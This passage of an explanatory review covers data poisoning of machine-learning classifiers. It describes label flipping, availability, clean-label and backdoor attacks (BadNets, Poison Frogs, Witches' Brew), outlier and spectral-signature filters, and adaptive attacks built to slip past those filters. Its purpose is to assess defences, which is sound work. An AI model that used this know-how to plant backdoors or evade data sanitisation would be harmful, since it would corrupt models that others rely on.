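# Outlier detection, adversarial training and ensembles as combined defences against data poisoning

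## How training data is poisoned and where defences act

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters samples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The idea goes back to attacks on security software in the 2000s. It has become more pressing as developers gather training data from the open web, where nobody vouches for most of the content. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites polling in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

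Three defences against data poisoning are often recommended together, sometimes with the claim that the combination restores a poisoned model's accuracy. An outlier filter scores training samples by how unusual they are and removes the highest-scoring ones. Adversarial training fits the model to inputs perturbed, within a set limit, to maximise its loss. A partition ensemble trains several models on disjoint parts of the data and predicts by majority vote. Whether the advice to combine them is sound depends a good deal on the attack, since attacks work in different ways.

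### Training as the minimising of an average

A classifier is a function F with adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, the weights). It takes an input x, say an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. A loss function L measures how far that output lies from the correct label y. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N training samples as small as possible:

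θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. Instead, training software uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change in θ reduces the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats.

The formula gives each sample a weight of 1/N, regardless of its source, but a small share of poisoned samples can still account for most of the loss. Take a training set the size of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in many poisoning experiments. It has 50,000 labelled images in ten classes of 5,000. If an attacker has poisoned 500 of them, the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls, is 1%. Late in training, the network fits nearly every clean image. Suppose the loss averages 0.01 on the clean images but is still 5 on the poisoned ones, which contradict what the network has learned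 so far. The 49,500 clean images then contribute 0.0099 to the overall average, and the 500 poisoned ones contribute 0.05. The poisoned images account for about five sixths of the remaining loss, so the next training steps go largely towards fitting them.

The network has enough capacity to fit the 500 poisoned images without losing what it learns from the clean ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, recounts an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels. If the attacker puts all 500 images into one class, they make up 10% of that class, and they may be nearly all of the training images that resemble one particular picture.

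The classic demonstration of data poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them, and only the samples near that boundary or on the wrong side of it fix its position. The attacker takes a sample from one class, labels it as the other, and shifts its pixel values in many small steps. After each step, the attacker retrains the model with the altered sample included and calculates which further change would most increase the loss on a separate validation set. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because the attacker maximises the error of a model that the victim trains by minimising the training loss.

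Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. A single crafted point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label alone, the first step of the attack, raised it much less.

One point in a hundred is the same 1% as in the example of 50,000 images, but the comparison overstates the attacker's power. A hundred images of 784 pixels each constrain a boundary only loosely, and results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on fresh samples. Their attacker also knew the victim's training data, which they acknowledge is generally unrealistic, and chose the label of the poisoned point, which is impossible where trusted people do the labelling. Applied to a deep network, the method would have to differentiate through the entire training run at every step,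 so later attacks rely on shortcuts.

### Four families of attack

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes what an attacker may change using two numbers, where ε bounds the change to a sample's features (for an image, its pixels) and ν bounds the change to its label. If ε = 0, the attacker can only flip labels. If ν = 0, the attacker cannot change any labels, and the attack is called "clean-label". The usual names for attacks can overlap because "label flipping" describes a method and "availability attack" describes a goal, so one attack can be both. The division into four families is a practical one.

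In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training samples but not the samples themselves. In the running example, an annotator might label 500 photographs of cats as dogs. Cinà and colleagues mention a real case in which a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search. The attacker needs control over only the labels, but random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones. Finding the most harmful set of flips is computationally intractable, so attackers use heuristics.

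An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did this with changes too small to see, at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. They optimised each change to push the training loss on its image close to zero. The network then has almost nothing to correct on that image and learns to link the added noise with the label. When every CIFAR-10 training image carried such noise, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from about 95% to 20%. When 80% of the images carried it, accuracy was still about 87%, slightly better than training on the clean fifth alone. At 40%, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The attacker needs no control over labels but must alter practically the whole dataset, and altering 500 images in 50,000 would presumably achieve nothing. Huang and colleagues meant the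 technique to protect people who do not want companies to train on their photographs. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small share of poisoned samples can do serious general damage to a deep network.

Targeted clean-label attacks are much more economical. The attacker wants an error on one chosen input, or a few, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Every poisoned sample has its correct label, so a person who checks the data sees nothing amiss. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, worked with a network's representation of an image, f(x), the vector of internal activations that the trained network computes for it. Consider a photograph t of a fish, which the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and an ordinary picture b of a dog. The attacker searches for the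 image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls x towards the fish in the representation, the second keeps x looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. An annotator will correctly label the result "dog". When the victim retrains the network's last layer, the class boundary rotates to put this image on the dog side, and the nearby fish is then classified as a dog too.

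One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images and was bound to fit them all. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, they needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded in at most 60% of attempts.

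Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, went further and attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch. They perturbed the poisoned images so that the gradient from these images points in the same direction as the gradient the target would produce if it were in the training set with the false label. Fitting the poisoned images therefore also pushes the network towards misclassifying the target. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a luggage scanner that works normally until one particular suitcase comes through. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (the 500 images of the running example) and pixel changes of at most 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of attempts against ResNet-18. On a harder benchmark, with changes of at most 8, it succeeded in 45%. The attacker must have the target image beforehand, know roughly what kind of network the victim will use, and control the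 pixels of a small part of the training set.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) superimposed a yellow square the size of a sticky note on training images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. They then stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

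In the running example, the attacker might stamp a small square on 500 pictures and relabel them all "ship". The attacker must control some training images and, in the basic version, their labels, and must also be able to add the square to the input at prediction time. The attacker does not need to choose in advance which input to have misclassified. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process on a customer's behalf. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who controls only a fraction of the training data and has no influence on the training procedure. Filtering the data only makes sense against this weaker attacker.

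### What the defender has to work with

The most basic assumption of a defence is that the defender runs the training. Someone who outsources training or downloads a finished model cannot filter the samples or change how the model learns from them.

Many methods also assume a trusted set, a small collection of samples that the defender has verified as clean. *SAGE* (2026) uses one with equal numbers from each class, together with a few samples verified as poisoned, so somebody must already have uncovered part of the attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that, of two older methods, DUTI requires clean validation data and TRIM does not. A trusted set can be hard to obtain because inspecting the images exposes flipped labels but not clean-label attacks, whose samples are designed to pass inspection. Against those attacks, the defender needs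 data of known origin.

A defender must choose how many samples a filter removes, but in practice seldom knows the poisoning rate. The running example has 500 poisoned images, so removing only 250 images leaves at least 250 poisoned ones, however good the scores are. Removing 5,000 discards at least 4,500 clean images. Experiments that give the filter the true rate avoid this problem.

The attacker's knowledge varies just as much. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes an attacker who sees the data, the architecture and the parameters at every training step. Other attackers know little and train a substitute model on similar data, in the hope that poison made for the substitute will also work on the real model. Whether the attacker knows about the defence matters most when judging it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression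 Settings*, the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. An attacker who also knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to get past that defence. For example, if a filter discards images far from the average of their class, the attacker also optimises the poison to stay close to that average. A test without adaptive attacks therefore measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

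### From collection to prediction

A model passes through four stages on its way to use, and poison normally enters at the first. Somebody collects the data, often with a program that copies whatever it finds online. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can simply leave poisoned images on the web and wait. In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain began to do something of the kind openly. As Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead the crawlers of AI companies to code full of deliberate errors. How much of it ends up in any training set is unknown. (For language models there is the further matter of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs.)

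The next stage is filtering, where the outlier filter acts. It may score the raw samples, for instance by how far an image's pixels lie from the class average. It may instead score the samples' representations, which changes the order of the stages. The defender first needs a model to compute the representations, usually one trained on the suspect data, then discards that model and trains a second one on the samples the filter kept.

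Adversarial training acts in the third stage, the training itself. It replaces the average loss with an average of worst cases:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

For each sample, adversarial training first finds the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the current model's loss, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed sample. Researchers developed it for a different threat, in which an attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model. It removes nothing from the training set, so all 500 poisoned images remain, with their labels unchanged.

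A partition ensemble acts before training and at prediction, the fourth stage. Before training, the defender divides the data into disjoint parts. A separate model is then trained on each part, so a poisoned image can influence only the model whose part contains it. At prediction, the models vote. Cinà and colleagues also catalogue defences that inspect or repair a finished model or screen the inputs sent to it.

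### Why one number is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt depends on the type of attack. Each test image with the trigger is an attempt in a backdoor attack, so a single trained model yields thousands, whereas a targeted attack needs a whole training run for each attempt. The 90% that Geiping and colleagues report comes from ten target pictures with eight newly trained networks each, or 72 successes in 80 attempts. It is not comparable with the 90.3% of stop signs that one BadNets model misclassified. In an availability attack, the harm is the fall in accuracy itself.

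Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It reveals an availability attack but is nearly useless for detecting backdoor and targeted attacks. A backdoor does not activate on a test set without triggers, and one targeted error in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if an attacker has poisoned at most k training samples. Certified accuracy at k is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and has such a certificate, so the figure is meaningful only when k is stated. It is a lower bound on accuracy under such poisoning, because an attack may or may not exist where a certificate is missing. It also covers only the inputs tested. For example, a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not extend to a photograph of the same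 sign with a note stuck on it, because that is a different input.

A worthless model can do well on any one of these measures. If a model labels every image "cat", a backdoor meant to make it answer "ship" has a success rate of zero, and the model's certified accuracy holds for any k because its answer doesn't depend on the training data. Its clean accuracy, however, is 10%. The backdoored sign detector has almost normal clean accuracy, but the attack nearly always works. Filters should also be judged by how much data they discard, as *SAGE* stresses. A filter that deletes half of the 50,000 images may well catch all 500 poisoned ones, but it would then also delete 24,500 clean ones.

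## Removing outliers from the raw data

The simplest outlier filters score input features, such as the pixel values of an image or the word counts of an email, rather than a network's representations. The reasoning, explained in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), is that poison resembling the clean data should hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to use unusual data points.

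The defender computes a summary of the data, such as the average of each class, and scores every sample against it. Without a trusted set, the defender must compute this summary from the poisoned data, which causes much of the trouble with these filters.

### Distance, loss and reconstruction

The sphere rule keeps a sample x with label y only if it lies close enough to the centroid μ_y, the average of all samples with that label:

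‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab rule considers only the line that joins the centroids of two classes. It projects the sample onto that line and keeps it if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_z⟩| ≤ s_y

Here z is the other class, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and r_y and s_y are the cut-offs. Suppose class A has its centroid at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0), and two samples labelled A lie at (0, 6) and (6, 0). Both are 6 units from A's centroid, so the sphere rule treats them alike. The slab rule gives (0, 6) a score of 0 and (6, 0) a score of 60. Only (6, 0) is nearer to B's centroid than to A's, and it is the sample that would pull the class boundary towards B. But the slab rule sets no limit on distance perpendicular to the line between the centroids, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) apply both rules together in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*.

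Other outlier scores don't require centroids. A nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each sample to, for example, its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards the isolated samples. A loss filter trains a model on the whole dataset and discards the samples that the model fits worst. In the running example, the poisoned images still have a high loss late in training, so a loss filter would find them easily then, but once the network has fitted them too, their loss is as low as that of the clean images.

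Singular value decomposition finds the few directions along which the data vary most. The filter rebuilds each sample from those directions alone and takes the part that it cannot rebuild as the score:

‖x − VVᵀx‖

where the columns of V are the main directions. An email that combines words which never occur together in ordinary mail would leave a large remainder.

An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, does the same job without being limited to straight directions. If it has learned from ordinary samples, it reconstructs them well and odd ones badly. The reconstruction error takes no account of labels, though, so a cat labelled "dog" scores the same as a cat labelled "cat". Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore attach a small classifier to the compressed version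 of the input and combine the two errors:

score = α · (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) · (classification loss)

Razmi and Xiong use a statistical model instead of a preset cut-off to split their detector's scores into two groups. An enhanced version takes the reconstruction error from a separate autoencoder and stops training the classifier early, before it begins to fit the poison. They report that this version works even when up to 30% of the detector's training data is poisoned, and that it does significantly better than earlier outlier detectors. They tested it on two-class problems from three image collections. Their attacks targeted a support vector machine rather than the detector, and they left backdoor attacks for future work.

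Clean-label poison is hard to detect from raw features. The attack by Geiping and colleagues changes each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the total change has a length of at most 3.5. Suppose an ordinary image lies 13 units from its class centroid. If the change points in an unrelated direction, the distance grows to √(13² + 3.5²), or about 13.5, which is well within the normal spread. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes more generally that samples that look alike can produce quite different gradients, so a sample's appearance is a weak guide to its effect on training.

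### Relabelling and retraining

A defender against label flipping can relabel suspicious samples instead of deleting them. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes giving each training sample the majority label of its k nearest neighbours, provided the majority is large enough. For example, if nine of the ten images closest to one labelled "dog" are labelled "cat", its label changes to "cat". This should work best far from the boundary between the classes, which is also where a flipped label does the most damage. Where the classes overlap, the rule also relabels genuine samples. According to the paper, this should happen about equally often in both classes, so the resulting errors should not favour either.

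It is less clear than this suggests whether outlier detection copes with flipped labels at all. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested it against two kinds of attack on linear classifiers. Poisoned samples optimised purely for damage, as in the method of Biggio and colleagues, lay so far from the genuine data that a filter removed most of their effect. Flipped labels do less harm to an undefended model, but they were much harder to detect, so they did more harm once the filter was in place. This is not surprising, since the features of a flipped sample are genuine and only its label is wrong.

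Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures a sample's effect on the trained model rather than examining the sample's features. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) proposed it for spam filters in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The defender trains one model on a trusted set and another on the same set plus one candidate sample, and rejects the candidate if the second model is clearly worse. RONI stopped some of the attacks that Nelson and colleagues tried.

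The obvious drawback is the computing time. The running example would need 50,000 extra training runs, or about five weeks at one minute each. Paudice and colleagues add that the method can overfit when there are few samples compared with features. It also seems badly suited to targeted attacks. A poisoned image that changes how the model classifies a single fish leaves overall performance unchanged, and if an attack combines 500 images, each may have no measurable effect alone.

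### Most of what a filter removes is clean

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison in the running example and wrongly flags only 5% of the clean images. It removes 450 of the 500 poisoned images. It also removes 5% of 49,500, or 2,475 clean ones. Of the 2,925 images that go, about 15% are poisoned. In general, if p is the poisoning rate, t the share of poison that the filter catches and f the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, the poisoned share of the removals is

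p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

At a poisoning rate of 1%, clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1. Even a filter that catches most of the poison can therefore remove more clean images than poisoned ones if it wrongly flags a small share of the clean images. For at least half of the removed images to be poisoned, the filter could flag no more than 0.9% of the clean ones.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged images. If people check them by hand, they look at more than five clean images for every poisoned one, and they would not recognise clean-label poison anyway. If the defender deletes them, losing 5% of the clean data may be acceptable. But an outlier filter deletes the unusual clean images, such as the cat photographed from above, and a model that never sees them will presumably do worse on such pictures.

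The 50 poisoned images that slip through are now about 0.1% of the training set. That is too few for an attack that needs a large share of the data. It may be enough for a targeted attack, because Shafahi and colleagues needed only about 50 images to attack a network when they retrained all of its layers.

The poisoning rate in an experiment therefore strongly affects how good a filter appears. If 10,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, the same filter would remove 9,000 poisoned images and 2,000 clean ones, so 82% of its removals would be correct.

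### An upper bound on the damage

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues found a limit on the harm that any attack could do against a given filter, but only for a fairly narrow case. In that case, the attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds q poisoned samples for every clean one. The filter lets through only the combinations of features and label in an admissible set A, which is fixed so that the poison cannot influence it.

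Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on one sample, and n the number of clean training samples. The argument starts from the average loss on new data, which is what the defender cares about. If the training set is large and the model does not overfit, this is close to the average loss on the clean training samples. Adding the losses on the poison that survived the filter can only make the figure larger, because a loss is never negative. So the loss on new data is, approximately, at most

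(1/n) · [sum of ℓ over the clean samples + sum of ℓ over the surviving poison]

This is also the quantity that the defender minimises in training, as long as the filter has not thrown away clean samples that matter. The trained model therefore does at least as well on it as any other model would, whatever poison the attacker has chosen. The defender can pick any θ for comparison and ask how bad the sum could get for that θ. With θ held fixed, the poisoned samples no longer interact, and the worst the attacker can do is to add the single most harmful admissible point over and over again. That gives

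U(θ) = (1/n) · [sum of ℓ over the clean samples] + q · [largest ℓ(θ; x, y) for any (x, y) in A]

Every θ yields an upper bound on the damage, and the smallest value of U(θ) is the best bound of this kind.

Suppose a linear model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and the worst point that the filter admits has a loss of 2. With one poisoned sample per hundred clean ones, the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.04. With thirty per hundred, it is 0.62. A stricter filter that limits the highest loss it admits to 0.2 would lower that bound to 0.08.

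Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound by repeatedly finding the most harmful admissible point for the current model and then adjusting the model to reduce U. Together, the points found form an actual attack. The worst possible damage lies between what this attack achieves and the bound, and for convex losses (those with no local minima in which training could get stuck) this gap closes as the dataset grows.

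They applied this to support vector machines behind a combined sphere and slab filter that used the true centroids. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dog and fish photographs, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with thirty poisoned samples per hundred clean ones (a poisoning rate of 23%). The bounds were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, three poisoned reviews per hundred clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The filter's effectiveness can therefore vary greatly between datasets.

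The bound limits the average loss but not the error on individual predictions, so it is not a certificate in the sense used so far and does not cover targeted attacks. It is approximate, because it assumes that training and test loss agree and that the outliers among the clean data are unimportant. It fails for neural networks because their losses are not convex, and an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess defences at the design stage. In practice, the most important assumption is that the filter is fixed. Nobody knows the true centroids, so a real filter has to estimate them from data that the attacker has partly poisoned.

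### Attackers who know the filter

Koh and colleagues tested five filters fitted entirely on the poisoned data: sphere, slab, nearest neighbours, loss and singular value decomposition. Each filter removed 5% of every class, which was more samples than the attacker had added. The models were again linear support vector machines. Earlier attacks, which took no account of defences, did not get past the filters. Koh and colleagues then built three adaptive attacks, which search for the most harmful poison that the filters will let through. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and added at most three poisoned samples per hundred clean ones.

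They ran the filters one at a time and counted the result of whichever did best against the attack. The table gives the highest error they report on each dataset with 3% poisoned samples.

| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Test error, clean data | Test error, poisoned and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews (positive or negative) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |
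| Dog and fish photographs | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | no appreciable rise |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

On the Enron emails, one poisoned message per hundred was enough to raise the error to 13%. One of the attacks also needed little computing, raising the Enron error to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

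These filters can fail partly because poisoned samples can be grouped together. A nearest-neighbour filter looks for isolated samples, but poisoned samples that lie close together are one another's neighbours. Such a group also pulls the main directions of the data towards itself, so singular value decomposition reconstructs it better. The model is also more likely to fit the group, because fitting one member means fitting them all, and this lowers the loss that the loss filter measures. Koh and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the filter, grouping the poison does not make an attack on two-class linear models less effective. Deleting exact duplicates does not help, since near-copies work as well. In their tests on Enron, handwritten 1s and 7s, and dogs and fish, the nearest-neighbour and decomposition filters contributed so little that the attacks would have done as well without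 them.

Sphere and slab filters resist this better, because 3% of the samples cannot move a class average far. But they still leave attackers room to place harmful samples. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the poor result on film reviews to the tens of thousands of words that have little to do with whether a reviewer liked the film. Each such word enlarges the space in which a sample counts as normal without widening the gap between the two classes, so an attacker can move a sample a long way without leaving the sphere.

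Estimating the centroids from poisoned data weakens the filter only slightly when the attacker controls little of the data, but makes it fail when the attacker controls a lot. When Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the true centroids with such estimates, thirty poisoned samples per hundred raised the error on handwritten 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%. The poison had shifted a centroid, which rotated the slab and let in points that the original slab would have excluded. At five per hundred or fewer, the filter still protected the digit classifier.

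All five filters performed poorly, but to different degrees. The sphere rule was indispensable because without it a poisoned point can be arbitrarily far away and do arbitrary damage. The slab rule lowered the error by a few percentage points. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably when the defender trained with a different algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker had planned for, while the attacks stayed effective against the other four filters. This advantage depends on the defender keeping its training method secret.

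Koh and colleagues doubt that a better detector would solve the problem. Even a filter with a perfect model of clean data has to admit every plausible point, and for many ordinary distributions an attacker can skew the averages considerably with plausible points alone. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as those from a faulty sensor, whereas an attacker coordinates all the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues tested only linear models and availability attacks, and they leave open whether the attacks would carry over to neural networks.

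Flipped labels get past a filter more easily than poison designed without the filter in mind. But when Koh and colleagues tried a label-flipping attack against their own filters, it did much less damage than the adaptive attacks.

### Regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, so an attacker can shift a poisoned sample's label by a small amount to limit the risk of detection. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses this in an attack that maximises α times the damage minus (1 − α) times the risk of detection. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The risk term depends on how far the poisoned samples deviate from a clean model's predictions.

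The attack was tested against several defences on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. TRIM, a loss filter for regression, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the samples with the smallest errors. SEVER removes samples with unusual gradients, and Huber regression limits the influence of large errors without removing any samples. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences made the predictions worse than using no defence. Even against poison that was not designed to avoid detection, some defences helped only when the poisoning rate was below about 15%.

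TRIM is the clearest example of how a filter can do harm. As the share of poisoned samples grows, the fitted line moves towards them. Eventually the clean samples have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so the filter removes the clean samples. In one synthetic example, this began at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned samples.

The defence that the paper proposes, BayesClean, replaces the single fitted line with a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a variance as well as a mean:

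σ² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the model at this input)

BayesClean rejects samples whose labels fall outside a band of a few σ around the predicted mean. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data raises the noise estimate, which widens the band. The defender therefore needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the poisoning rate, and the filter does not have to discard genuine samples to meet a quota. At low poisoning rates, BayesClean is only competitive with the older defences. It does better than they do when more than 20–30% of the data is poisoned, which is plausible for a fleet of identical sensors with the same security hole but far above the 1% of the running example. Here too, the filters sometimes made predictions worse when neural networks replaced linear regression. A wider band also lets through any poison inside it, and the attack in these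 tests was not designed to exploit that.

### Beta poisoning

Beta poisoning, an availability attack that Cinà and others introduced in 2021, builds each poisoned sample as a weighted mixture of genuine samples from one class and labels it as another. For example, a blend of several ship images might be labelled "airplane". In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed that these mixtures lie unusually close together and near the centre of the class they imitate, and they based four filters on this observation.

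One filter reverses the usual nearest-neighbour rule and flags a sample if its average distance to its neighbours is too small. Another flags any sample labelled "airplane" that lies too close to the average ship, and a third finds such samples by clustering the distances instead of setting a threshold. The remaining filter flags a sample if the majority label among its nearest neighbours differs from the majority label in a neighbourhood twice as large.

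On two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), the two threshold filters found every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones. The clustering filter did almost as well. The filter that compares neighbourhoods caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples, but only 55% of the samples it flagged in MNIST and 62% in CIFAR-10 were poisoned. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, the other three filters still classified more than 99% of the samples correctly.

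However, the test conditions favoured the filters. The poisoning rate was 20%, and Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which requires already knowing which samples are poisoned. Judging by its reported figures, the neighbourhood filter flagged roughly a fifth of the clean digits. At that rate, if only 1% of the data were poisoned, about one flagged sample in twenty would be poisoned. The filter for samples that lie too close together would also have a weaker signal, because by default it averages over the nearest tenth of the dataset. Those neighbours can all be poisoned when the poisoning rate is 20%, but at least nine in ten would be clean in the running example.

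It is also awkward that one defence discards samples for being too close to their neighbours while the standard one discards them for being too far away. Each rule fits the attack its designers had in mind. A defender could apply both, but an attacker could still place poisoned samples at the distances in between, where most of the clean data lie. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test such an attack, and they leave attacks optimised to evade their filters to future work.

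## Finding poisoned samples in a trained model's representations

A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and a change to one is small compared with the ordinary variation between photographs, so a filter on raw data can hardly detect it. But that pixel predicts the label on its own, so the later layers of a network trained on the poisoned images learn to respond strongly to it. A filter can look for this response in the representations.

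*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images with the same label. Outlier scores computed from a late layer clearly separated the two groups, while scores computed from the pixels overlapped. Filtering images by their pixels failed even without the random flips and shifts of ordinary training, which move the trigger around.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains why poisoned and clean samples can produce different activations even when the network assigns them to the same class. A backdoored network classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of such signs, but it classifies a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed-limit sign because it has detected both a stop sign and a note.

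### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all images with one label and record the representation R(x) of each, from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from every representation.
4. Find v, the direction along which the centred representations vary most (their top singular vector).
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
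6. Delete the 1.5m images with the highest scores, where m is the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks possible.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose ten images carry the label "ship" and each representation has only two numbers. Eight images are genuine ships, two at each of the points (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The other two are poisoned and lie at (10, 0). The class average is (2, 0). The variance is 16.8 along the first coordinate and 7.2 along the second, so v points along the first. The genuine ships score 1 or 9, and the poisoned images score 64. A defender who expects two poisoned images deletes the three highest-scoring images, which removes both poisoned images and one genuine ship.

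If the poisoned images lie at (5, 0) instead, the filter removes none of them. The variance along the first coordinate is now only 4.8, so v points along the second. The real ships all score 9 and the poisoned images score 0, so the defender deletes three real ships.

The covariance, which records the variance in every direction, shows why. If p is the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the poisoned and clean averages, the covariance of the whole class is

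Σ = (1 − p) Σ_clean + p Σ_poison + p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the "spectral signature". It adds a variance of p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages, which comes to 16 in the first example and 4 in the second. The filter works when this addition outweighs the natural variation in every other direction. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the groups, up to a small share of errors, if

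‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

where σ² bounds the variance of either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must lie about 7.7σ apart. At 1% they must lie about 24.5σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: the first example falls well short of it, and the filter still works.

In the original experiments, the attacker stamped a pixel, an X or an L on images from one CIFAR-10 class and added them to another. The 250 or 500 poisoned images equalled 5% or 10% of the target class's clean images, or roughly 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. Before filtering, the networks gave the attacker's label to 74–99.9% of test images with the attacker's mark. In 14 of the 16 main tests, the filter left ten or fewer poisoned images, and in the worst it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network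 makes the same mistake. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one varied class of "pets".

The filter needs a bound on the amount of poison, and this bound sets how many images it deletes from each class. With m = 500, as in the running example, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes. That is 7,500 images, or 15% of the dataset, and at least 7,000 of them are clean.

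### Activation clustering

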